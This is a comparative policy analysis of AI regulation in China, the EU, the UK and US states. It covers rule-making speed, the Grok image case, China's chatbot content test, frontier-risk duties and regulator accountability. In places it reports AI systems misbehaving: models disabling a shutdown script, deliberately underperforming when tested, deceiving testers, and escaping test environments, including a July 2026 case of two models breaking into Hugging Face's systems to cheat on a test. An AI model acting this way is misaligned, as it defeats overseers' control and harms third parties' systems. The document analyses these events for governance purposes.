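### China's statutes are slow too

The Personal Information Protection Law took effect 376 days after its first draft was published, and the Cybersecurity Law took effect after 696 days. The recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect 1,205 days after the CAC published a first draft of changes in September 2022. That draft was mainly about penalties, and the amendment's article on AI was added later.

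A general AI law has taken China longer still, and unlike the EU, it does not yet have one in force. In 2017 the Chinese government set 2025 as the target for a preliminary framework of AI law and ethics, and it planned a comprehensive statute along the way. According to Chambers, it later turned towards existing laws and narrower rules, with unified legislation still under study.

Democratic governments can also act quickly when they bypass the legislature. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the largest models, which is faster than any of the CAC's rules. The order lasted less than 15 months. The CAC's rules have lasted longer, partly because the same leadership has stayed in power.

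Ofcom's codes of practice are the closest match to a CAC rule in the table, because a single regulator wrote them under powers that a legislature had already granted. They took 494 days from Ofcom's first consultation, about two and a half times the CAC's median and 40% longer than its slowest set of rules, but less than half the time the Online Safety Act took. Comparing regulators with each other, rather than a regulator with a parliament, therefore removes most of the gap between Chinese and European timetables.

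### What a month of comment changed

The CAC does consult the public. It allowed about a month for comments on its draft generative AI rules, and the final version differed in ways that mattered to companies.

Besides dropping the fines and the demand for accurate output, the CAC removed a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content and a requirement to verify users' identities, though other laws still require verification. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final text requires them to take effective measures to improve the data in those respects, which is more feasible for a developer working with billions of web pages.

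The final measures are also narrower in scope than the draft, which referred to developing generative AI as well as using it. They cover only services offered to the Chinese public. China Briefing's *China's Interim Measures to Regulate Generative AI Services* (2023) points out that this excludes services aimed at users abroad.

A draft can become stricter after public comment, as the CAC's companion rules did for children. The draft allowed minors to have emotional companions with a guardian's consent, but the final rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. For other products, the rules became narrower. The draft covered anything that imitated a human personality and interacted emotionally with the public, and the CAC later added express exemptions, such as one for customer service bots.

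The CAC acts quickly because it avoids a vote in a legislature, where opponents could hold a rule up for years, not because it ignores everyone affected.

### The Grok images, by date

In the Grok case, authorities in several countries faced the same product at the same time. X gave all its users access to Grok's tools for generating and editing images in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. Within weeks, people were using them to digitally undress women and children in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that put the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more.

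Ofcom moved first among the three Western authorities. It contacted X on 5 January, gave the company until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). It issued legally binding requests for information a week later. On 3 February, Ofcom warned that such investigations typically take months.

By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this problem immediately, but it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in early December. Almost 11 months after the investigation began, Ofcom had not issued the provisional notice that must come before any finding against X.

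**The European Commission** opened its investigation on 26 January, two weeks after Ofcom. It said it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had still not reached a decision by 3 December.

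The Commission's other cases suggest that this pace is normal. An earlier investigation of X, over its blue checkmarks among other things, lasted two years before the Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025. A case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram has been even slower. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now reply before any final decision.

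**American states** made the fastest formal demand. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. Two days later he told xAI to stop creating and distributing the images immediately (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He gave the company until 20 January to confirm that it had stopped (Digital Policy Alert, *California Attorney General issued cease and desist demand to xAI*). On 17 February he was still seeking that confirmation (The Standard, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

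Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and a court order against further breaches. The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Both cases must still go through the courts.

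Malaysia and Indonesia took more drastic action, announcing temporary bans on Grok in January, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Neither country had a dedicated AI regulator on the Chinese model, but their communications authorities could restrict a service before settling the details with the company.

X began changing Grok within days of the first inquiries. It limited image generation and editing to paying users, which, Virginia's lawsuit argues, "simply made that generation profitable". By 15 January it had announced measures to stop the Grok account on X from producing intimate images of people. No authority had yet found that X had broken the law, so publicity and the threat of bans and penalties probably explain the change. The measures were incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*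 (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images after users said the people in them had not consented.

New law arrived before the investigations finished. From 6 February, it was a crime in the UK to create such an image of an adult without consent or to ask for one. Parliament had already passed the offence, so ministers only had to bring it into force. The EU used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will solve the problem when the Commission has yet to enforce its existing ones against X.

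### How quickly the CAC punishes

In April 2026, seven months after its labelling rules took effect, the CAC told local authorities to act against three ByteDance apps that had failed to label AI-generated content properly. They were Jianying (a video editor), Maoxiang (a companion app) and Jimeng AI (an image and video generator). Mills reports that the apps received warnings and orders to fix the problem, and does not mention fines. He doesn't say when the inquiries began, so their length can't be compared with that of Ofcom's.

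The CAC's wider campaign against misuse of AI produced far larger numbers. By 2 September it had led to the removal of more than 5.61 million items and action against about 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps, according to the CAC's notice of that date. Local offices did much of the work. The Zhejiang office visited its main platforms to advise each one separately, and the Beijing office had platforms improve how they detect new variants of banned content.

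These totals are a poor measure of how fast the CAC can investigate a company. Most of the cases involve individual posts and accounts, including people who used AI to put public figures into fake kissing scenes and others who rewrote *Journey to the West* as lurid nonsense. Platforms can delete such material in minutes. Ofcom has to establish whether X's whole system for assessing and reducing risk met the law, which takes much more evidence. It does not order the removal of particular posts. The CAC also partly masked the names of the accounts and apps it listed and did not say how long any case took.

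DiDi is a better comparison because the CAC investigated a large company and imposed a serious fine. The CAC announced its review of the ride-hailing company on 2 July 2021 and stopped new sign-ups the same day. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove DiDi's main app. It fined DiDi on 21 July 2022, 384 days after the review began, while the Commission took 718 days to issue its first fine against X. The CAC still took more than a year, so its main advantage was that it could restrict DiDi's business within the first two days, before it had proved any wrongdoing.

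China's competition authority acted faster than the CAC, fining Alibaba 107 days after announcing its investigation, so quick punishment in China does not depend on the CAC.

Ofcom has much less freedom to act early. It can ask a court to restrict a service before an investigation ends, but it needs almost as much evidence for this temporary order as for a permanent one (Griffiths, 2026). In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths, Ofcom's director of online safety, concedes that the court-led process does not allow "particularly speedy action". He suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order urgent, temporary changes, with limits and safeguards.

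Imposing a fine is also quicker than collecting it. By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the Online Safety Act, up from six in January. They went to 11 providers and totalled more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Griffiths explains that most of Ofcom's early cases involved small services based overseas, often without British assets to seize, and he expects larger companies to be more likely to pay. X has asked the EU's General Court to overturn its €120 million fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). In China, DiDi publicly accepted its fine the day the CAC announced it.

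### A central office against 27 governments

The AI Act can be used to compare concentrated and divided enforcement because it contains both. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the Office had been very cooperative before August and now expects providers to have their documents ready. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

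Member states were much slower. Seven months after their 2 August 2025 deadline for choosing authorities, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, though it left out some authorities that governments had already chosen. The bans on certain AI practices already applied, but a person harmed by a banned practice could not always tell which national body to complain to.

Concentration explains only part of this difference. The AI Office already existed when the member states' deadline passed, and it had another year to prepare before its powers began. Sending a letter is also easier than setting up an authority, which in many countries requires a new national law. Even so, division clearly delayed enforcement, because 27 governments had to act instead of one office, and the whole EU has working enforcement only once the slowest government has acted.

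### Where the speed comes from

Having a single regulator seems to make little difference to how fast rules are made. The EU's model duties took 1,438 days longer than China's generative AI measures to go from proposal to taking effect. About three-quarters of that gap arose before the final texts were published, while the EU's institutions negotiated a statute, and the rest arose because the EU gave companies longer notice. None of it comes from the number of bodies that would later enforce the law. A single European AI regulator would have had to wait for the same Parliament and Council, unless they had first given it the power to write the rules itself.

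Sharing the work did not slow the CAC down either. Seven bodies signed the generative AI measures, more than signed any other rules in the table, and those measures took the least time. Three signed the deep synthesis rules and four the labelling rules, and both took nearly a year. Five sets of rules are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that the CAC is fast because it works alone, since the leadership can get seven ministries to sign a rule quickly when it wants one soon.

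Investigations support the same conclusion. The Commission alone enforces the Digital Services Act's risk duties against X, and Ofcom alone enforces the Online Safety Act, yet neither has finished its investigation of Grok. They spend much of their time gathering evidence that will survive a challenge, sending provisional findings to the company and considering its reply. The division of powers did not delay the start, since several authorities opened their cases within about three weeks of one another. But it did leave the gap in British oversight of the separate Grok service, which only a change in the law could fill.

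A democracy that wanted the CAC's pace could therefore gain more from changing its regulators' powers than from merging the regulators. Delegated rule-making would save the years a new statute takes, as Ofcom's codes suggest. A temporary power like the one Griffiths proposes would let a regulator limit the damage while it investigates, the stage at which the CAC moved fastest against DiDi. Merging regulators would help mainly with gaps like the one around Grok and delays like those in the member states. It would also cause an initial delay, since the legislature would have to create the new body and the body would have to hire staff before it could investigate anyone.

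## What each system covers, from chatbot content to frontier risks

When a company wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public, the CAC's filing process examines what the model says about the state, whether it discriminates and whether it leaks private information. It does not examine whether the model could break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. The EU and California have rules on those dangers for the largest models, and New York's take effect in January 2027, but none of the three has officials test a chatbot's answers before it opens to the public.

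### The test for a Chinese chatbot

Two documents have set out the Chinese test. The first was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The organisations that helped to draft the standard included companies that face the test, such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek.

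Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
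| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Poor answers in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless replies in medicine or finance | 20 |

The first group includes harming the nation's image, which no democratic regulator could treat as a safety risk. A European privacy or equality regulator would recognize most of the other groups.

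The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting material from a website or other source, a company must examine a random sample of it. If more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy", meaning it contains any risk in the first four groups, the company may not use that source. Once the data is assembled, the company's staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% of that portion must be clean.

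The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

To test the model, the company writes three banks of questions and updates them monthly. The largest has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that it should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The third bank prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that declines to discuss China, although the answers must still avoid the 31 risks.

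Suppose a company tests its model with 1,000 questions drawn at random from the largest bank. Its staff find a listed risk in 70 of the answers, so 93% are clean. Software checks the answers to another 1,000 questions and flags 60, so 94% are clean. Both results are above the 90% minimum. The company then asks 300 of the questions that the model should refuse. The model refuses 288, or 96%, which is above the 95% minimum. It also refuses 12 of 300 questions that it should answer, or 4%, which is below the 5% maximum. The model passes these tests, but it would have failed if it had refused only 284 of the questions it should refuse, one short of 95%.

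The 90% pass mark allows one answer in ten to contain something on the list, but it applies to the model's raw output, before the company's filters have removed anything. The keyword list and other software are supposed to catch much of what remains. Officials can check both layers with the two test accounts the company supplies.

The mark also combines all 31 risks, so a model could do badly on one and still pass. A company's bank of 2,000 questions could include only the required 20 about endangering someone's health, and a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The model could give a dangerous answer to all ten and lose just one percentage point. The refusal test might not catch this either, since its questions need to cover only the first two groups. However, the CAC runs its own evaluation after the company's, so officials may demand more than these minimums.

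The standard is formally voluntary. *TC260 National AI Standards*, by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, lists it as "recommended", unlike the mandatory standard on labelling AI content. But the standard's introduction says that it supports filing, and a company that ignores it risks not getting a filing number. In a note to their English version, translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were unsure whether China could enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies were competing fiercely and updating their models frequently.

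### Dangerous abilities

None of the standard's 31 risks specifically concerns weapons of mass destruction, malware or a model escaping its developer's control. A company could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or harm to health, but the standard does not require one.

Such a question would also reveal little about what the model can do, because a content test records only the model's answers. To measure an ability, testers give the model a difficult task, such as breaking into a practice network, and see how far it gets, often with the model's safeguards turned off. A model that refuses every question about hacking may still be able to hack well, and someone who removes its safeguards can then use that ability. Removing them is easier when the developer has released the weights.

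In the 2024 document, TC260 did tell providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the risk that someone might use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in the fourth chapter, and the assessment covered only chapters five to eight, so providers did not have to show that they had tested for these dangers.

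The 2025 standard leaves the passage out, perhaps because a general warning did not fit a document made up of requirements and pass marks. But the standard that companies use for filing now covers frontier risks less than its predecessor did, even though the models have become far more capable.

The newer standard goes beyond content in some respects. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They must also keep training computers separate from those that serve customers, to prevent data leaks and improper access. The standard does not address whether a model could get out of its environment by itself.

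China's content controls also cover chatbots that run on a phone, even though their answers never pass through the company's servers. These chatbots must have a keyword filter on the device, keep safety logs and receive updates when the phone is online. Three of the 133 services that the Cyberspace Administration of China added in September and October 2026 run on phones.

### Models that never open to the Chinese public

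Filing covers only services for the Chinese public, so a developer that sells only abroad or uses its model only internally never takes the test. A laboratory could train a very capable model and use thousands of copies to write code or design its successor without the CAC examining the model.

The standard has some influence on training through its data rules. Officials can see the company's records when it files, after it has trained the model. If the company never files, they may never see those records.

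In another respect, China's coverage is unusually wide. The test applies regardless of the model's size, the company's revenue or the computing power it used. Even a small firm must go through it if its companion app runs on its own model. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk and the American state laws target a small number of developers, so they don't cover most chatbots.

### From content to loss of control

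China has dealt with frontier risks mainly in a separate series of documents, the AI safety governance frameworks. TC260 has published one each September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared the latest under the CAC's guidance.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the 2024 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. That version also recognised that AI could help people without specialist training make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might increase suddenly and far more than expected, and it made preventing loss of control one of its principles. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*,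 from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, reports that the 2025 version also classified risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them.

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside more familiar ones such as data poisoning.

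TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and that its progress might outrun human foresight and control. A section on models says they may gain unauthorised access to systems, get round security, deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of others that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test.

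The framework also separates two kinds of cyberattack. In one, a person uses AI to carry out an attack that would once have needed much more skill. In the other, an agent with a legitimate task decides by itself to attack a system to help it succeed. A keyword list would be little use against the second kind, because the user may not have typed anything forbidden.

The framework partly reflects China's particular interests, since it counts foreign export controls on chips and software among the risks to AI safety. But it treats cyberattacks and loss of control much as Western laboratories and regulators do, so the CAC no longer sees AI only as a problem of online speech.

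However, the framework is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, describes it in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) as a benchmark that regulators may follow. The May guidelines probably carry more weight because the CAC and other government bodies issued them directly, but Chinese guidelines normally rank below ministerial rules and have no penalties of their own. The generative AI measures are binding, and the filing standard is almost binding in practice, but neither contains a test for loss of control.

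CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, as saying that China urgently needs routine, professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. The filing standard already tells companies to look for backdoors, so he presumably wants a more reliable check than the companies' own.

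Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped prepare the framework, described to CNR a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. TC260 could build this into the filing process by adding tests of models' abilities to the next version of the standard. This would not require a new regulator, but the CAC would need testers who could do much more than judge whether an answer was acceptable.

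### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must test their models with current methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, sale and use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and the machines that hold them against theft and attack.

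The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a model before its release, whereas the process at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) starts when a company wants to offer a service.

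The code of practice for general-purpose models sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. A company that signs it must consider four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and test the model during development and before release. By the time the model goes on the market, the company must normally have given the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

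The company can put the model on the market without waiting for the office to agree, and argue about the report afterwards. The EU thus looks for more serious dangers than the CAC does but has less power to stop a model before its release.

The EU AI Act is least clear about models that companies develop or use internally. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, yet Article 55 refers to risks from development. The Act's introductory text also says, in a passage about models used only for a company's internal work, that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could rely on the exemption and the AI Office on the other two passages, and the courts have not yet decided which prevails.

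### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law's main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not cover developers whose models all use less computing power, however capable those models are.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

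A large developer must publish a policy that explains how it tests for such risks, what it will do about them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The policy must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. None of the other systems covers unreleased models as clearly.

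The company writes the policy itself, though, and the state cannot reject one it finds too weak. Under SB 53, a company with a vague policy has less to comply with than one that has made precise promises. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined such policies from twelve companies because new laws increasingly rely on them. It used 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to establish what each policy committed its company to do.

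SB 53 and the EU's code both refer to loss of control, but Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues in *All Governances Papers* that policymakers still lack a shared and usable understanding of the term. A developer and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether an event counted.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach as California's law but will give large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident after determining that one has occurred. California gives them 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

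### Testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute in the UK and CAISI in the US study the dangerous capabilities that China's filing test does not cover. But if a developer keeps a model private, it can decide which version these bodies test and how long they have to test it.

Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and test them. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute, which has no power over Moonshot, thus found a weakness that China's filing standard does not require anyone to look for.

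### Coverage by harm and by stage

The first table compares the four systems by type of harm.

| Harm | China | EU | California and New York | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal or offensive content | Tests before public launch | Platform and product rules, mostly after release | Consumer and chatbot laws, mostly after release | Ofcom, for chatbots under the Online Safety Act |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Non-binding frameworks; no specific test for filing | Duty to assess and reduce the risk | Duty to publish and follow a safety policy | Tests by agreement |
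| Cyberattacks by AI | Non-binding frameworks; no test of ability for filing | Duty to assess and reduce the risk | Duty to publish and follow a safety policy | Tests by agreement |
| Loss of control | Non-binding frameworks and guidelines on agents | Duty to assess and reduce the risk | Duty to publish and follow a safety policy | Tests by agreement |

The second follows a frontier model from training to public use. New York's duties apply from 1 January 2027.

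| Stage | China | EU | California and New York | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Rules on data, which officials check at filing | Notice to the Commission; risks from development | Policy on testing and on protecting unreleased models | No general duty |
| Internal use | Outside filing; ethics review of some research | Unclear before release | California: policy must cover it, with regular summaries to the state | No general duty |
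| Release | CAC must accept a public chatbot | Report to the AI Office, without approval | Published safety information, without approval | Tests by agreement |
| After release | Monitoring, complaints and new checks after major updates | Incident reports; AI Office can evaluate or withdraw the model | Incident reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Ofcom for some content; no general duty to report incidents |

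China's oversight is strongest on content at release and weakest on dangerous abilities in models still inside the lab. The EU covers more of a frontier model's life, but it is uncertain how its rules apply before release. California most directly addresses developers' internal use of their models, though it relies on what developers choose to promise and report.

### The July 2026 incident

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a test, according to Stan, who describes the break-in as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. The models were inside OpenAI when the break-in began, and the harm was to another company's computers. Testing the models' answers to 2,000 questions about offensive content would not have helped prevent it.

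**The EU** appears to have had no special warning, so Brando Benifei complained that it had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. 高 reports that he also called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office could not have compelled OpenAI to answer at the time because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

The duty to report serious incidents already applied, and OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI may not have broken the rules, since it may still have had time to report when it published its post, and it could argue that the testing exemption covered the whole event. The exemption would be harder to use for a model already on sale in the EU, which may matter because Stan identifies one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. The AI Office can now ask OpenAI about these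 issues directly.

**California** had a reporting law, SB 53, in force, but it may not have covered the incident. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An intrusion that hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage might not qualify. The attorney general could still act if OpenAI had failed to follow its own published policy on internal use. Even if OpenAI had reported the incident, the report might not have become public, because the state keeps such reports out of its public records.

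The British and American testing bodies had no legal right to be told about the incident, so if either knew before the public did, someone had chosen to tell it. Police and prosecutors can investigate computer intrusions, but criminal hacking laws generally require a person who intended to gain access, a requirement that is difficult to apply when a model selected the target.

**China** had no supervisory power over OpenAI, which does not offer its services there. Two months later, TC260 included a very similar case in its new framework, without naming the companies. Models had broken out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems. TC260 attributes the framework's examples to industry reports, so Chinese officials, like European ones, seem to have relied on what companies made public.

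The CAC might not have done better if the laboratory had been Chinese. The model was still being tested, so it would not have reached the filing stage, and the standard would not have required a test for this behaviour. But since November 2025, CAC rules have required operators of Chinese networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. The company that suffered the break-in might therefore have alerted the CAC quickly, under the CAC's cybersecurity rules rather than its AI rules.

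The investigation also showed a drawback of strict safeguards. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. A rule that made models refuse anything resembling hacking could have hindered the defenders too. Testing what a model can do, and controlling who may use its most dangerous abilities, avoids some of this problem.

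Merging regulators would not have given any of these authorities earlier notice. The EU already had a single office for frontier models and China had its lead regulator, but neither had a clear rule requiring developers to report promptly when a model under test escapes. Such a rule could work with one regulator or several, as long as it applied before release and named the body to receive the report.

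## Who can hold the regulator to account

A regulator that learns of a dangerous model in time may still ignore the warning, or use it against a company that the government dislikes. Four tests help to establish whether outsiders could find out and put things right:

- Published reasons: does the regulator explain its decisions in enough detail for other companies to follow them and for critics to dispute them?
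- Open budget and staffing: can outsiders see what it spends, how many people it employs and how it organises them?
- Appeal to an independent court: can someone harmed by a decision ask a court that the regulator doesn't control to cancel it?
- Answerability to elected bodies: can elected politicians question the regulator, change its powers or remove its leaders?

The CAC does worst on all four, but none of the Western regulators passes every test easily.

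| Test | CAC | AI Office | Ofcom | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Short notices; the DiDi decision withheld | Required by treaty; public versions omit trade secrets | Must publish details of enforcement | Publishes rules, complaints and orders |
| Budget and staffing | No central budget or organisation plan found in 2022; some local offices publish theirs | Part of a larger Commission department | Own annual report and accounts | Own budget and annual reports |
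| Court appeal | Unclear for the central office | EU courts can cancel decisions and change fines | A tribunal checks whether the decision was lawful | Federal courts |
| Elected bodies | Answers to the party leadership | Parliament can question it, but can dismiss only the whole Commission | Parliament questions it; a minister appoints the chair | Congress controls its powers and money; the president can fire its commissioners |

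### What the CAC publishes about itself

Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law at Yale, examined the CAC's openness in the 2022 study for DigiChina. Chinese agencies typically publish a "three determinations" document that sets out their duties, structure and staffing. Horsley found none for the CAC, which had released little more than the names and short biographies of its director and four deputies.

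The CAC had not published its annual budget or final accounts either, although the industry ministry, which regulates some of the same companies, published both. State Council regulations require administrative agencies to report each year on how they disclose information, but Horsley found no such report from the CAC and no channel on its website for requesting information.

The CAC can defend this secrecy on the ground that it is a party body as well as a state one. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court held that the disclosure rules generally do not cover information produced by party organisations. The State Council later advised that, in principle, a merged party and state body should follow the rules when it carries out government functions in its own name. Some do, including the administration that protects state secrets, which publishes an annual disclosure report.

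Several of the CAC's local counterparts are now fairly open about their budgets. The Beijing cyberspace office's *中共北京市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室2026年度部门预算信息公开* (2026) gives a budget of about 259 million yuan (US$39 million), 47% of it for specific projects. It also lists the office's divisions, including one for online enforcement and another for data and technology. But when the Shaanxi cyberspace office (2023) published the 2023 budget for a cybersecurity emergency centre, it left out the centre's internal structure because the office's own secrecy committee had decided to withhold it.

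The central CAC does not appear to have followed Beijing's example of publishing a budget. The State Council's general office (2025) published its budget for 2025, so the CAC's position near the top of the system does not explain this apparent omission.

### The unpublished DiDi decision

When the CAC fined DiDi about US$1.2 billion in July 2022, it published a short statement and a longer interview with an unnamed official. The official listed 16 violations, including taking nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and collecting 107 million items of facial recognition data from passengers.

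The CAC withheld the decision itself on national security grounds. Horsley notes that outsiders therefore can't see the precise legal basis for the fine or what prompted the cybersecurity review. DiDi's share sale in New York did not seem to need Chinese approval under the law at the time, and the CAC proposed a rule covering such listings only after it had opened the case. The review lasted over a year, although the rules generally allowed 45 days, or up to three and a half months in contested cases. Horsley argues that the length of the review and the lack of a public decision suggest the CAC may have acted more for political reasons than to protect data. Horsley adds that DiDi may have angered the CAC by going ahead with the sale after the regulator had asked it to wait.

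A regulator can have good reasons to hide details that would help an attacker. The official's list also gave other companies a fair idea of which data practices to avoid. But it did not cover when the CAC might open a review without clear authority, which is the part of the case that most needed explaining.

The CAC disclosed even less about two other companies that it put under review shortly after DiDi. It announced no results, and the companies themselves reported that they had fixed unspecified problems. In May 2023 the CAC barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, an American chip company. It said the products posed serious security problems but did not describe the problems.

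### Can a company sue the CAC?

Horsley found no lawsuits against the central CAC and only a few against its local counterparts. In 2019 a court in Harbin ruled that the city's cyberspace office was not an administrative organ and could not be sued. The following year, Shanghai's office was the defendant in a case about a request for information. It had answered the request and apparently did not dispute that it could be sued. The court dismissed the case because the information was exempt from disclosure.

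These two cases do not settle the matter, and neither do the offices' own descriptions, which differ and do not bind a judge. Beijing's budget calls the office an administrative organ, the status that the Harbin court denied to its counterpart. The Guangzhou cyberspace office's *2025年中共广州市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室部门预算* (2025) describes a party office that also has government functions. Shanghai's office calls itself the party department for online ideology in its *上海市2026年市级单位预算* (2026).

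At the time of Horsley's study, the CAC's enforcement rules let companies challenge a penalty through an official review or a lawsuit, but those rules were written for online content. The CAC's website offered only a director's mailbox and a way to report breaches of party discipline. A company that disagreed with a security assessment of its data exports could ask only the CAC for a reassessment, which was final.

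New enforcement rules that took effect in June 2023 cover the CAC's other fields as well as content, and they require penalty notices to include the procedure and deadline for seeking a review or suing. This is an improvement on paper. DiDi accepted its fine, and a company that wanted to challenge one would still have to persuade a court to hear a case against an office of the party's Central Committee, then keep working with that office.

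The filing process makes it even harder for AI companies to challenge the CAC. The CAC apparently keeps asking for changes instead of formally rejecting a chatbot, so the company has no refusal to appeal and no written reasons to show a judge.

### Superiors instead of voters

Companies and the public can influence the CAC's rules by commenting on drafts, as they did with the generative AI measures. But Horsley found that the CAC sometimes allowed less than the usual 30 days for comment and did not publish the yearly rule-making agenda that State Council regulations call for. Commenters also can't force the CAC to justify a decision it has already made.

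The National People's Congress can also inspect how agencies carry out its laws. But its members do not win their seats in competitive national elections, and the party that directs the CAC also controls the legislature.

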